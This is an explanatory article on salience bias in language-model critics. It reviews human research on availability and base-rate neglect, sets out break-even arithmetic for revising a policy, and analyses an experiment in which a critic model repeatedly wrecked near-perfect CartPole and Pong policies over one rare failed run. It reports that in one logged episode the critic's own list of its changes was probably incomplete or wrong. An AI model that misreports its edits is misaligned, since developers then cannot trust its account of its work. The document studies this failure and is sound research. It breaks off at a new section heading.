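# Salience bias in language models: how one vivid failure distorts a review of many results

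## What salience bias is, and how much weight a rare failure deserves

Salience bias is the tendency to give a striking item more weight in a judgement than its frequency and consequences justify. Psychologists and economists have studied it and closely related biases in people since the early 1970s. It now matters in practice for language models because developers give them several pieces of evidence about how something performed, such as test runs, reviews or documents, and ask them to judge or improve it.

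A language model might read the records of 20 test runs of a small program meant to balance a pole on a moving cart, then have to decide whether to change the program. The pole stays up until time runs out in 19 runs and falls almost at once in the other. The failed run is the obvious one to study, since it contains a mistake and the others don't, and the model can probably find a plausible cause in it. But a change that fixes this failure may also break whatever kept the pole upright in the other 19 runs.

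A *rollout* is one complete run of an agent or controller on a task, recorded with its actions and score. A *policy* is the rule that sets what the agent does in each situation; for a program as simple as the pole balancer, it can be a short list of numbers. A *critic model* is a language model that reads evidence about a result and proposes a revision. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) used the term "salience bias" to describe critic models that saw several rollouts of one policy and focused their revisions on the worst one.

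A critic shows salience bias when it reacts to a failure more strongly than the failure's frequency and consequences warrant. Identifying the bias therefore requires working out how strong a reaction is warranted. The arithmetic is not hard, but the answer is less obvious than it looks. This section starts with the research on humans, which is the source of the name and is more mixed than the name suggests.

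### The human research behind the name

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut works most of the time because common things are usually easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants (K, L, N, R and V), each of which appears more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. For most of the letters, 105 of the 152 people thought the first position was more common. Words that begin with K are easier to search for than words with K in third place. Paying participants for accuracy made no difference in a variant of the study.

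Another of their experiments is closer to the case of the 20 runs, because the subjects received all the data. They listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate set of listeners recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

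Those listeners heard one name every two seconds and had to rely on memory. A language model has the whole text of the evidence in its input while it answers, so availability in the strict sense is an awkward fit. A third experiment in the same paper fits better, since nobody had to remember anything. Tversky and Kahneman drew a grid of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked about paths that run from top to bottom through one symbol per row. Paths with five Xs and one O make up about 40% of the total, and paths with six Xs about 33%. Of 73 people, 54 thought the all-X paths more numerous. Other people got the same problem as a card game: six players each receive a card from a deck in which five-sixths of the cards carry an X. Now 71 of 82 gave the right order. The grid put individual instances before the reader, and the card version stated the proportion. (Tversky and Kahneman did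 not credit the card players with better arithmetic. They thought these people had switched to another shortcut, choosing the outcome that most resembled the deck.)

Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled experiments on ease of recall and found a medium-sized effect on judgement. They also found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it would reduce the standard effect by up to a third. The feeling of ease explained only part of the effect, so there may be other causes.

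A related error is neglecting the base rate, which is the overall frequency of something before one looks at the particular case. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described an experiment in which people read a personality sketch and judged whether the person described was an engineer or a lawyer. One group heard that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times higher in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Kahneman and Tversky also reported this pattern in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, where they argued that people predict whatever best matches their impression of the case, with little or no regard for prior probability. A critic model that diagnoses a policy from one failed rollout,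 despite 19 recorded successes, would make much the same mistake.

People do not always neglect the base rate, though. In *How People Use Statistics* (2023), Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues gave two groups of people the same problem with different stories. In one version, a computer picks urn A with probability 25% and urn B with probability 75%. Urn A holds 80% green balls and urn B 20%, and the ball that comes out is green. In the other, 25% of a city's cabs are Green and 75% Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that a Green cab caused an accident. The chance of urn A, or of a Green cab, is 0.25 × 0.8 divided by (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2), which is 57%. In the urn version, many people answered exactly 25%, the base rate, and others answered 50% or 80%. In the cab version, far more people answered about 80%, which is the witness's reliability and ignores the base rate.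 Hardly anyone in either version gave an answer near the average, so the average alone would not have shown how people answered.

Bordalo, Conlon and their co-authors explain this by salience. One source of salience is contrast, which a feature has when it strikingly favours one hypothesis over another. Another is prominence, which a feature has when it is visually striking or already on the reader's mind. Their subjects used the statistic attached to the salient feature and ignored the rest. Stating the problem in counts of cases instead of percentages is known to help, and they use their model to explain why, but in their experiments a new error appeared when the question named only one of the two hypotheses. A failed rollout among successes already has contrast, and printing it in full as one of three examples adds prominence.

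Economists had already built the same idea into a theory of choice. In *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, a person choosing between lotteries replaces the true probabilities with weights that favour the salient payoffs. In a simplified version for the 20 runs, if a reader gives the one failure ten times the weight of each success, the failure makes up 10/29 of the judgement, or about 34%, though it is only 5% of the runs.

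Labelling an example as unusual may not protect a reader from it. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) gave people a vivid story about one person on welfare, telling some that the person was typical of recipients and others that the person was atypical. A control group was told nothing about typicality, according to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*. Macmillan's textbook summary, *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, reports that attitudes to welfare became more negative in both of the labelled groups. Of the human results, this one bears most directly on a critic model that sees a rollout under the heading "worst of 20", because the critic may generalise from the rollout even though the heading is accurate.

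Research on persuasion does not support the idea that vivid evidence always beats dull evidence. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory work in 1982 and judged the vividness effect "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, and added that it can shift them in either direction. In two experiments by Collins and colleagues (1988), people found vivid messages more persuasive, but those messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did.

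Blondé and Girandola then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students, and found that vivid messages did shift attitudes, by 0.31 standard deviations, and intentions, by 0.39. Without the outlying studies, these effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22, which are small. The effect on attitudes was also weaker for negative topics, such as detecting a disease, than for positive ones, such as selling a product. This is slightly at odds with the idea that failures are what hold people's attention, though a message on a negative topic is different from a bad result in a set of good ones. Effects varied widely among their experiments that directly compared stories or anecdotes with statistics. The effect on intentions was 2.22 in one, while the effects on attitudes were 0.12 and −0.08 in two others.

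Some of that variation may come from differences in how much the audience cares. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, analysed 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when emotional engagement is high, for instance when the threat is severe or the issue concerns the reader's own health. They found that statistics persuade more when engagement is low.

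There is decent evidence that people misjudge frequencies when individual cases stand out, but only patchy evidence that vividness persuades by itself. For language models, "salience bias" is best read as a description of behaviour in which one item gets too much weight, without specifying the cause.

### What one failure implies about the failure rate

Calling a weight excessive requires some idea of the right weight. Start with frequency. Suppose a policy fails each run independently with some unknown probability p, and that before any run every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After k failures in n runs, the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), and the average of that distribution is

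(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The prior acts like two imaginary runs, one failure and one success, added to the real ones. For one failure in 20 runs, the estimate is 2/22, or about 9%, and there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between roughly 1% and 24%. For one failure in three runs, the estimate is 2/5, or 40%, and the 95% range is about 7% to 81%.

A critic model that saw three rollouts, one of them a failure, and treated them as a fair sample would be right to rate the policy poorly. But that rating may be wrong if someone selected the three. If they are the best, median and worst of 20, the failure was included because it was the worst run, and even a good policy's worst run will usually be bad. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing 20 runs without a failure, so its worst run is a failure in the other 64% of cases.

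| True failure rate | Chance that the worst of 20 runs is a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 99% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |

The table also shows that a failed worst run is weak evidence about a policy. A good policy might fail 5% of the time and a poor one half the time. A failure in one run picked at random favours the poor policy by 0.5 to 0.05, or ten to one, but a failure in the worst of 20 runs favours it by about 1 to 0.64, or only 1.6 to one. The record of the failure may be word for word the same in both cases, but its value as evidence about the policy depends on how the run was chosen.

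Suppose a careful reader knows that a display shows the best, median and worst of 20 runs, but doesn't know how many runs failed. Under the uniform prior, every number of failures from 0 to 20 is equally likely. A failed worst run rules out zero, and a successful median run rules out more than half. Ignoring an exact tie at ten, that leaves 1 to 9 failures, with an average of five. The estimated failure rate is then (5 + 1)/22, or 27%, which is three times the 9% that the full count supports. The reader has reasoned correctly, but the estimate is high because the display omits the count. Some over-reaction to a best-median-worst display is therefore reasonable, and only over-reaction beyond that should be called salience bias.

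Prior knowledge can compensate for a small sample. Suppose the reader has reason to expect a failure rate of about 5%, and is as confident in it as if they had seen one failure in 20 earlier runs. If three new runs drawn at random include one failure, the estimate rises to 2/23, or 9%, instead of 40%. The expected 5% is a base rate, the kind of information that subjects in the engineers-and-lawyers experiment ignored.

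These figures treat each rollout as either a success or a failure. Many tasks give graded scores instead, and the worst run may be only slightly worse than the rest. The same reasoning applies to graded scores, but the useful summary is their average and spread.

### When a fix is worth trying

Frequency settles how bad the policy is. Whether to change it also depends on what the change could win or lose. Suppose a proposed fix succeeds with probability q and raises the score by G, and otherwise lowers it by L. The expected change is

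qG − (1 − q)L,

which is positive only if

q > L / (G + L).

This is the break-even rule. Equivalently, the odds that the fix helps rather than hurts must exceed L to G. The odds form also covers edits that might do nothing, since having no effect adds neither gain nor loss.

For the pole balancer that succeeds in 19 runs of 20, a perfect fix would raise the success rate by 0.05, and a disastrous one would lower it by 0.95. The fix is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 0.95/(0.05 + 0.95), or 95%. If the worst plausible outcome is milder, say a loss of 0.20, the threshold drops to 0.20/0.25, which is still 80%. For a policy that succeeds in 5 runs of 20, a perfect fix would gain 0.75 and a disastrous one would lose 0.25, so the threshold is only 25%.

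In the extreme case where a fix either repairs everything or breaks everything, G is one minus the current success rate and L is the current success rate. The fix therefore needs a chance of success equal to the current success rate, which means that the better a policy already works, the more confident a critic needs to be before changing it.

It is also harder to be sure why a good policy failed. If 15 of 20 runs fail, a critic can look for a cause that the failures share. If only one fails, the apparent cause may be an accident of that run, such as an unlucky starting position or a random push. So q tends to be low in the cases where the rule requires it to be high. This is why a critic that makes a change whenever it finds a failure will do well on bad policies and badly on good ones, even if each of its diagnoses sounds reasonable.

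The calculation changes if the critic's proposal can be tested before anyone adopts it. If a developer runs the revised version and keeps it only when it scores at least as well as the original, L falls to little more than the resources the test uses. Even fixes that are unlikely to work may then be worth proposing.

### When a rare failure deserves great weight

The calculation so far treats a toppled pole and a dangerous failure alike. A more severe failure makes G larger. Suppose an assistant that books medical appointments deletes a patient's record in one test run of 20. If an ordinary failed booking counts as 1 unit of harm and a deleted record as 100, a fix that prevents the deletions gains 0.05 × 100 = 5 units per run. If the worst the fix can do is make the assistant refuse the bookings it used to complete, the loss is 0.95 units per run. The fix then needs only a 0.95/5.95, or 16%,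 chance of success, compared with 95% when all failures count equally.

That argument holds only if the harm a botched fix might do is milder than the harm it is meant to prevent. If a bad edit could make the assistant delete records in the 95% of runs that used to go well, L rises by the same factor of 100 and the bar returns to 95%. On fairly thin evidence, a severe failure justifies a cautious fix, such as a refusal or a request for human confirmation, but not a redesign.

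A severe failure in a small test also carries more information than its rarity suggests. If deletions happened once in a million runs, the chance of seeing one in 20 runs would be 1 in 50,000. A developer who has seen one should consider that rate very unlikely and return to an estimate nearer 9%. Twenty clean runs, however, are only weak evidence of a low failure rate. They are compatible with a rate of up to about 14%, because a policy that fails that often has a 5% chance of showing no failure in 20 runs.

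How much weight a rare failure deserves also depends on scale. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day. Pernice and Aranguri point out that a harmful behaviour at that rate will rarely appear in testing before release and will almost inevitably appear afterwards.

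The chance of success a fix needs to break even is the same at any scale, because running a system a million times multiplies both the gain from a good fix and the loss from a bad one by a million. But a larger scale justifies more work on the decision, since investigating a failure, collecting more runs and testing a repair are done once, while the benefit recurs with every use. One odd failure may not be worth an afternoon in a script that will run 30 times, but it may be worth months in a system with millions of users. Those months should go into raising the chance of success before anyone makes the fix.

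Part of that work is finding out how rare the failure is, and plain repetition is a slow way to do it. Liu and colleagues note that a reliable estimate of a one-in-100,000 event may take on the order of a million samples. Their own method starts many responses from the same language model, each with an equal share of the total probability, and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished responses by how likely they look to end in the rare event. It then copies responses in promising groups that have few members and drops some from unpromising groups that have many. Each group's total probability stays fixed, so if one response carrying a weight of 0.001 becomes ten copies, each copy carries 0.0001. At the end, the weights of the responses that reached the event add up to an estimate of its probability, and Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however one sorts the responses.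 The method can therefore spend extra computing on responses that look likely to fail without, on average, overstating how often failures occur.

Pernice and Aranguri estimated the rate of rare failures in a model by using a less safe version of it. They took Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a version that had lost most of its tendency to refuse, and blended the two models' scores for each next word in varying proportions. The blends complied with harmful requests often enough to measure in about 100 runs. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the blend moved towards the original model, so they extended the line to estimate the original's rate. To test these estimates, they took harmful requests that the original had refused in all of 100 runs, and checked how well the estimates separated those it complied with at least once in 100,000 runs from those it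 never did. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs. It needs a related model in which the failure is common, and the straight line is an observed pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

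## The experiment that named the bias

The May 2026 experiment by Abu Hara and colleagues is a fairly clean case of over-reaction to a rare failure. A simulated pole falling over hurts nobody, so severity gave the critic no reason to give one bad run extra weight. The critic's task was to raise the average score over 20 rollouts, and a failure mattered only as far as it lowered that average.

Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito came across the bias while building a system in which a language model improves small controllers by reading records of how they behaved. They noticed it when comparing ways of showing the model those records. They ran the system on ten tasks and studied the critic's decisions closely on two of them, CartPole and Pong.

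### The two tasks

CartPole is the pole-balancing task, and its rules are in *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test tasks. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. At every time step, the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and each step earns one point. The run ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart reaches the edge of the track, or after 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500.

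The policy takes four numbers as input: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. It multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant to get a total for "push left", then does the same with different weights and a different constant for "push right". It pushes in the direction with the higher total. The whole policy therefore consists of ten numbers, four weights and a constant for each direction.

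Only the difference between the two totals affects what the cart does. One policy in the logs, which averaged 490 steps, gave the pole's angle a weight of −1 in the left total and 6 in the right, and gave its angular velocity weights of −0.5 and 6. When the pole leans or falls to the right, the right total rises above the left, and the cart moves back under the pole.

Each run starts with all four readings at random values within 0.05 of zero. Nothing after that is random, so the 20 runs of one policy differ only in their starting values. If a policy scores 500 in 19 runs and much less in the other, it has a real weakness that only certain starting values expose.

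The experiment used a simplified version of the 1972 arcade game Pong that Zhou, Grover and colleagues (2025) wrote for *Prompted Policy Search*. The policy moves the left paddle against an opponent that never misses. The policy earns a point for each return, and the run ends when it misses or after three returns, so a run scores 0, 1, 2 or 3. Its inputs are the paddle's height, the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and the ball's velocity in both directions. It uses 18 numbers to turn these inputs into three totals, and the highest total again determines whether the paddle moves up, moves down or stays still.

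A good Pong policy can be very simple. In one logged episode, the critic rewrote a policy that had averaged 0.05 points. The new "up" total was the paddle's height minus the ball's height, the "down" total was the reverse, and the "stay" total was zero. (The totals were also multiplied by 0.9, which doesn't affect the choice.) The new policy scored a perfect 3.00. It works because the two heights carry equal weight, so the paddle comes to rest level with the ball. If one weight is much larger than the other, the paddle settles somewhere else.

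### How the two-call system works

Each cycle begins with a language model proposing the policy's numbers. Abu Hara and colleagues took most of the prompt from Zhou and colleagues. The prompt is a request to find the maximum of "a mathematical function", with no mention of poles or balls. It includes the policies already tried, their average scores, the target score, and an instruction to propose new values between −6 and 6 with one decimal place.

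Zhou and colleagues' basic system uses only scores, and policies that need different repairs can have the same average score. An average of 450 on CartPole could mean that every run ended near step 450, or that 18 runs were perfect and two failed immediately. Abu Hara and colleagues therefore added a second call, to a critic.

After the first call, the program runs the proposed policy 20 times and records every state, action and reward. The critic receives a description of the task, the policy's numbers and some evidence from those runs. It replies with revised numbers, then explains what it changed and why. The program runs the revised policy 20 times, keeps whichever version has the higher average, and adds that version to the history for the next cycle.

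Each cycle, which Abu Hara and colleagues call an episode, takes two calls and 40 rollouts. They ran each experiment ten times per task, with 100 episodes (200 calls and 4,000 rollouts) in each run. That gives 1,000 revisions per task for every version of the system.

Both calls went to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that anyone can download and run. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, it has 20.9 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and fits in 16 GB of memory. It is small, but it can easily do the arithmetic for 20 runs. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it scored 80% at medium reasoning effort on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students.

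Another group has since run the full system, which includes measures against salience bias. In *Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control*, Irshayyid, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, using the same language model and a smaller budget of 25 cycles. On CartPole, the full system found a policy that scored 500 in all five experiments. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the rollout record was too long for the model's input, and the system stopped before the critic's first revision. The group did not run the version that produced the salience bias, so that finding still rests on the original experiment.

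### Why the critic saw three rollouts

The critic receives only a selection of the records, partly because they are so long. Twenty full CartPole rollouts can contain 10,000 time steps, each with four readings and an action. In early trials, Abu Hara and colleagues found that giving the critic everything led to incoherent edits, and for most tasks the full records would not have fit in the input.

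They first examined a version in which the critic saw one rollout and the program always adopted the revision. The revision lowered the score in 34% of CartPole cycles and 31.6% of Pong cycles. They attributed most of these drops to unrepresentative rollouts. If the critic saw an unlucky run, it diagnosed a problem that the policy mostly did not have, and its repair damaged behaviour that had worked in the 19 runs it hadn't seen. If the run was typical, the same kind of diagnosis often led to a large improvement. The critic could not tell from one record which kind of run it had seen.

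The three-rollout variant was meant to fix this. The critic saw the best, median and worst of the 20 rollouts, along with the scores of earlier policies. If all three showed the same mistake, the mistake was probably systematic. If only the worst one showed it, the critic could recognise an exception and leave the rest of the policy alone. But the display did not include a count of failures, and the prompt always called for a revision, even when the policy was nearly perfect.

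The natural comparison is the one-rollout variant, in which the critic saw only the rollout whose score was closest to the average. In both variants, the critic had to revise every time, and the program kept the better version.

| | CartPole, one rollout | CartPole, three rollouts | Pong, one rollout | Pong, three rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score per revision | +16.0 | +5.6 | +0.64 | +0.16 |
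| Harmful revisions | 29.3% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Average size of edit | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.4 |

The critic made larger edits with three rollouts but gained less from them. The average improvement was about a third of what it was with one rollout on CartPole, and about a quarter on Pong. The share of harmful revisions hardly changed, though. The gap on CartPole is about one percentage point, and with 1,000 revisions on each side, chance alone could easily produce a gap of two. Since seeing the worst rollout did not make harmful revisions much more common, the lower average must come mostly from harmful revisions doing more damage, helpful ones improving less, or both.

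The three-rollout variant had a higher average score than the one-rollout variant on six of the ten tasks, including CartPole, where it averaged 432 against 416. The lead on CartPole is small compared with the standard deviations across repeated experiments, which were 60 and 89. The three-rollout variant did far worse on some tasks with continuous movements. It averaged 110 against 170 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and 194 against 380 on a pole balancer that can vary the force of its pushes. Since both variants discarded revisions that scored worse, a critic could make many bad edits and still end up with good policies. The case for salience bias therefore depends more on what the critic did in individual episodes than on these scores.

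### How often harmful revisions cited the worst rollout

Abu Hara and colleagues went through all 2,000 episodes of the three-rollout variant on CartPole and Pong, scanning the critic's explanations and comparing scores before and after each revision. They classed an episode as a "salience-problem regression" if it met three conditions:

1. The critic's explanation explicitly mentions the worst rollout.
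2. The worst rollout scored strictly below the median rollout.
3. The revised policy had a lower average score than the original.

The second condition excludes failures that are typical of the policy. If the worst and median rollouts have the same score, about half the runs or more did as badly as the worst, so a critic that concentrates on the worst run is looking at the policy's main problem.

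On CartPole, 304 of the 1,000 revisions were harmful, and 233 of those (76.6%) met the definition. On Pong, 323 revisions were harmful, and 101 of those (31.3%) met it. Abu Hara and colleagues also loosened the second condition so that the worst rollout only had to score no higher than the median and lower than the best. The figure for CartPole stayed at 76.6%, while Pong's rose to 80.8% (261 of 323).

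The gap between 76.6% and 31.3% comes mainly from how the tasks are scored, not from the critic's behaviour. CartPole scores can take hundreds of values, and the worst rollout was below the median in all 304 harmful revisions, so they all met the second condition automatically. Pong has only four possible scores, so ties are more likely, and the worst and median rollouts tied in 61.5% of its harmful revisions. In the remaining 124 or so, the worst rollout was below the median, and the critic mentioned it in 101 of them (roughly 81%), about as often as on CartPole.

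The looser Pong figure is a poor measure of bias because it includes many cases in which at least half the runs failed in the same way. In those cases, a critic that mentions the worst rollout may have correctly identified the problem.

The strict figures also have a weakness. Every harmful CartPole revision met the second and third conditions, so 76.6% is just the share of harmful revisions whose explanation mentions the worst rollout. This figure would be more informative if compared with the same share for helpful revisions. A mention also does not prove that the rollout caused the edit, especially since the critic wrote its explanation after the new numbers.

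Abu Hara and colleagues sorted all 1,000 Pong episodes by how the three displayed rollouts compared. This breakdown is better evidence because it depends on scores rather than the critic's wording.

| Scores of the three rollouts | Episodes | Average change after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst equal to median, best higher | 491 | +0.62 |
| Median equal to best, worst lower | 382 | −0.35 |
| All three different | 127 | −0.09 |

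When the worst rollout was typical, the critic's revisions raised the average score by 0.62 points out of a possible 3. When the median rollout matched the best one, so that the worst was the exception, the revisions lowered it by 0.35 points. Salience bias would produce this pattern, because a critic that always fixes the fault in the worst rollout will help when most runs share that fault and do damage when most runs are fine.

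The harm came more from the size of the losses than from their number. The group of 491 includes all the harmful revisions in episodes where the worst and median scores were equal. There were about 199 of these, or 40% of the group. In the other 509 episodes, only about 24% of revisions were harmful. The critic therefore lowered the score more often when the policy was bad, but still raised scores overall, because a bad policy's score has little room to fall and much more to rise. Some of the contrast in the table would therefore appear even if the critic paid no special attention to the worst rollout.

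The critic still had enough information to be more careful in the group of 382. A careful reader would infer a 27% failure rate from such a display, counting any score below the best as a failure. Even at that rate, an edit that either repairs everything or breaks everything would need a 73% chance of working to break even.

### Three logged episodes

Abu Hara and colleagues printed the critic's full explanations for three harmful revisions. They chose the three as illustrations, and one is the largest drop they found, so these cases don't show the typical damage. The average revision in the three-rollout variant was slightly helpful. But the explanations let readers follow what the critic did with the evidence.

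In the first, a Pong policy averaged 2.95 points over 20 runs. The worst run scored 2, and the median and best both scored 3. The maximum possible score is 3, so 19 runs were perfect and one fell one point short.

The critic noted that the paddle never moved in the worst rollout and concluded that the weights for staying still were too strong. It also looked at the other two rollouts, where the paddle sometimes moved near the end, but wrote that "the long-term reward only reaches 3.0" in them, even though 3.0 is the highest possible score. It then changed six of the 18 numbers, and the average fell to 0.15, or three returned balls in 20 runs.

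The changes suggest why. The old "up" total had weights of 2.4 on the paddle's height and −2.8 on the ball's height, and the old "down" total had −3.0 and 2.8. The two heights were close to balanced in both totals, as they need to be for the paddle to follow the ball. The critic cut the ball's weights to −1.5 and 1.0 and left the paddle's unchanged. The paddle's own height now counted for much more than the ball's, so the paddle probably moved more, as the critic had wanted, but it would tend to drift away from the ball.

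In the second episode, another Pong policy averaged 2.75 over 20 rollouts. The worst rollout scored 0, and the median and best scores were both 3. The policy lost five points out of 60, three of them in the worst rollout, so no other rollout can have scored 0. The critic's response seems to take this into account. Its stated aim was to avoid over-fitting to "the rare failure case seen only in rollout 17", and it proposed preserving the general structure of an earlier policy that had averaged 2.90.

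It nevertheless rewrote the whole pattern of weights to stop the paddle lagging behind the ball in rollout 17. The explanation describes this as a focused adjustment that slightly increased the influence of the paddle's height. The new "up" and "down" totals gave the paddle's height a weight of 1.5 and the ball's height 1.0, an imbalance in the same direction as in the first episode. The average fell to 0.15 again.

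In this episode, the critic correctly described the failure as rare but still built its revision around it. This fits poorly with the simplest account of salience bias, in which the critic mistakes a rare failure for a common one. The critic may have misjudged how much its edit could break, or it may have made a change because the prompt asked for a revision. Telling the critic how often a policy fails would not necessarily have prevented this mistake.

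The third episode had the largest drop. A CartPole policy averaged 497.30 steps out of 500 over 20 runs, with a worst run of 446 and a median and best of 500. The worst run fell 54 steps short, which lowers the average by 2.7, the whole difference between 497.30 and 500. The other 19 runs must therefore all have been perfect, including those the critic did not see. A critic in the one-rollout variant would have seen one of those perfect runs, because 500 is much closer to the average than 446 is.

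The critic wrote that in the worst rollout the policy "repeatedly toggled actions" when the pole was only slightly off balance, and over-reacted when the cart's velocity jumped. Of the five changes the critic reported, the two it explained first were meant to make the policy less sensitive to the pole's angle. They moved the angle's weight from −1.3 to −1.1 in the left total and from −1.4 to −1.2 in the right total. But the policy acts only on the difference between the totals, and the difference between these weights stayed at −0.1, so the critic's main repair had no effect on what the cart did.

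The critic's change to the constant in the right total, from 2.6 to 2.4, did have an effect. The constant in the left total was 2.6, so the policy now pushed left when the two totals were otherwise equal. The revised policy also has a weight of −4.8 on the cart's velocity in the left total and 1.0 in the right total. These weights favour pushing the cart in the direction it is already moving, so after the first push or two the policy keeps pushing the same way until the pole falls.

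The critic turned a nearly perfect policy into one that averaged 9.55 steps, which is worse than chance. When *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (nickjalbert, 2020) chose each push by flipping a coin, most runs lasted between 10 and 30 steps.

The five reported changes do not fully account for this. The critic did not mention changing the velocity weights, but a policy that already had those weights, along with the others the critic reported, would have dropped the pole almost at once instead of averaging 497. The critic's list of changes is therefore probably incomplete or wrong, which is another reason to be cautious about a measure that relies on what the critic wrote.

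Whatever the exact edit was, the decision to make one was poor. A perfect repair would have gained 2.7 points, and the actual edit lost 487.75. By the break-even rule, an edit with those stakes needs a chance of success above

487.75 / (2.7 + 487.75) = 99.4%.

The same calculation gives about 98% for the first Pong episode, where the critic could have gained 0.05 points but lost 2.80. It gives about 91% for the second, where the critic could have gained 0.25 points but lost 2.60.

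These thresholds use losses that the critic had no way to know in advance. It might reasonably have predicted that a small edit would do little damage. But if the maximum loss on CartPole had been 50 points, a revision would still have needed a 95% chance of helping to be worth the risk. About 30% of the critic's CartPole revisions in this variant were harmful. Even if all the others had been complete repairs, a 70% chance of gaining 2.7 points would have justified risking a loss of only about six points.

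## Other explanations for the same results

Risking a nearly perfect policy for 2.7 points is a bad decision, but a critic could make it for reasons other than salience bias. A critic that has to change something every time, or that can't predict what its edits will do, would also damage good policies. It would probably still mention the worst rollout, because that is where a good policy's only visible fault is.

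### The missing comparison

Abu Hara and colleagues report that 76.6% of harmful CartPole revisions came with an explanation that mentions the worst rollout, but they don't give the share for the other 696 revisions, which left the score the same or improved it. The table shows what 76.6% would mean under three made-up values for the missing share.

| Share of the other 696 that mention the worst rollout | Harmful, if the explanation mentions it | Harmful, if it doesn't |
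|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 17% |
| 76.6% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 27% | 50% |

In the first row a mention is a warning sign, in the second it means nothing, and in the third it is mildly reassuring.

The Pong figures provide a partial check. Where the worst rollout was below the median, the critic mentioned it in 81% of harmful revisions. Where the worst and median rollouts tied, the critic mentioned the worst in 160 of about 199, or 80%. So it brought up the worst rollout about equally often whether or not that rollout was below the median. That could be a strong form of salience bias or a habit of discussing whatever is in the prompt. All three printed explanations also mention the median and best rollouts, so a scan for mentions of either would have counted the same three episodes.

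Requiring the worst rollout to score below the median doesn't help much on CartPole either. If a poor policy's rollouts last between 100 and 200 steps, the worst one will score below the median without being an outlier.

### Good policies have little room to improve

A policy at the maximum score can only stay there or fall, whatever the critic attends to. This ceiling effect could explain the entire difference in the Pong breakdown between policies whose worst rollout was typical and policies whose worst rollout was an exception.

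If the critic ignored the rollouts and its revised policies averaged the same score whatever it started from, the average change in each group would be that score minus the group's starting average. A difference of 0.97 points between the starting averages would then produce the observed gap (a gain of 0.62 against a loss of 0.35). The starting averages could easily differ by more. If 15 of 20 runs score 0 and the rest score 3, the average is 0.75, and with the proportions reversed it is 2.25.

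A comparison with the one-rollout variant would help here. The critic saw only one rollout in that variant, but the program still recorded all 20 runs, so Abu Hara and colleagues could sort its 1,000 Pong episodes by their best, median and worst scores. If policies with one exceptional failure also lost about 0.35 points there, displaying the worst rollout could not be the reason.

### Three displayed runs as a sample of twenty

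If a critic mistook the best, median and worst runs for a fair sample, it would over-react even without giving the failure extra weight for being striking. A list of the three scores would mislead it as much as the three full records.

However, the critic also had the policy's average score, which was enough to correct the error in the logged Pong episodes. Every imperfect Pong run loses at least one point, so an average of 2.95 out of 3 means that at most 5% of runs were imperfect, however many runs there were. In one of those episodes, the critic itself called the failure rare. The sampling explanation may still hold for policies with middling scores, where many different patterns of failure can produce the same average.

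### Compulsory and clumsy edits

The prompt in both variants required a revision every time. Abu Hara and colleagues categorised the harmful revisions from their earlier version, in which the critic saw one rollout and the program always adopted the result. The most common kind was an unnecessary change to a nearly perfect policy, which occurred in 14.2% of all CartPole episodes and 12.6% of Pong episodes. The critic made these changes without a worst rollout to fixate on, and justified them by citing risks that had not materialised. Showing it a worst rollout may only give it a better justification for an edit it would have made anyway.

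The critic was also bad at predicting what its edits would do. The full system shows the critic a median rollout and summary figures instead of the worst rollout. In one of its logged CartPole episodes, the policy averaged 436 steps. The critic changed one weight slightly and moved the constant in the left total from −1.8 to −1.5, saying this would narrow the gap between the two constants. But the constant in the right total was −2.0, so the edit widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.5. The revised policy averaged 173 steps. Abu Hara and colleagues attribute the failure to numerical hallucination.

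Random variation between evaluations is a weaker explanation. Abu Hara and colleagues attributed fewer than 1% of episodes to it in the version that always adopted the revision.

### Whether stated reasons show what drove the edit

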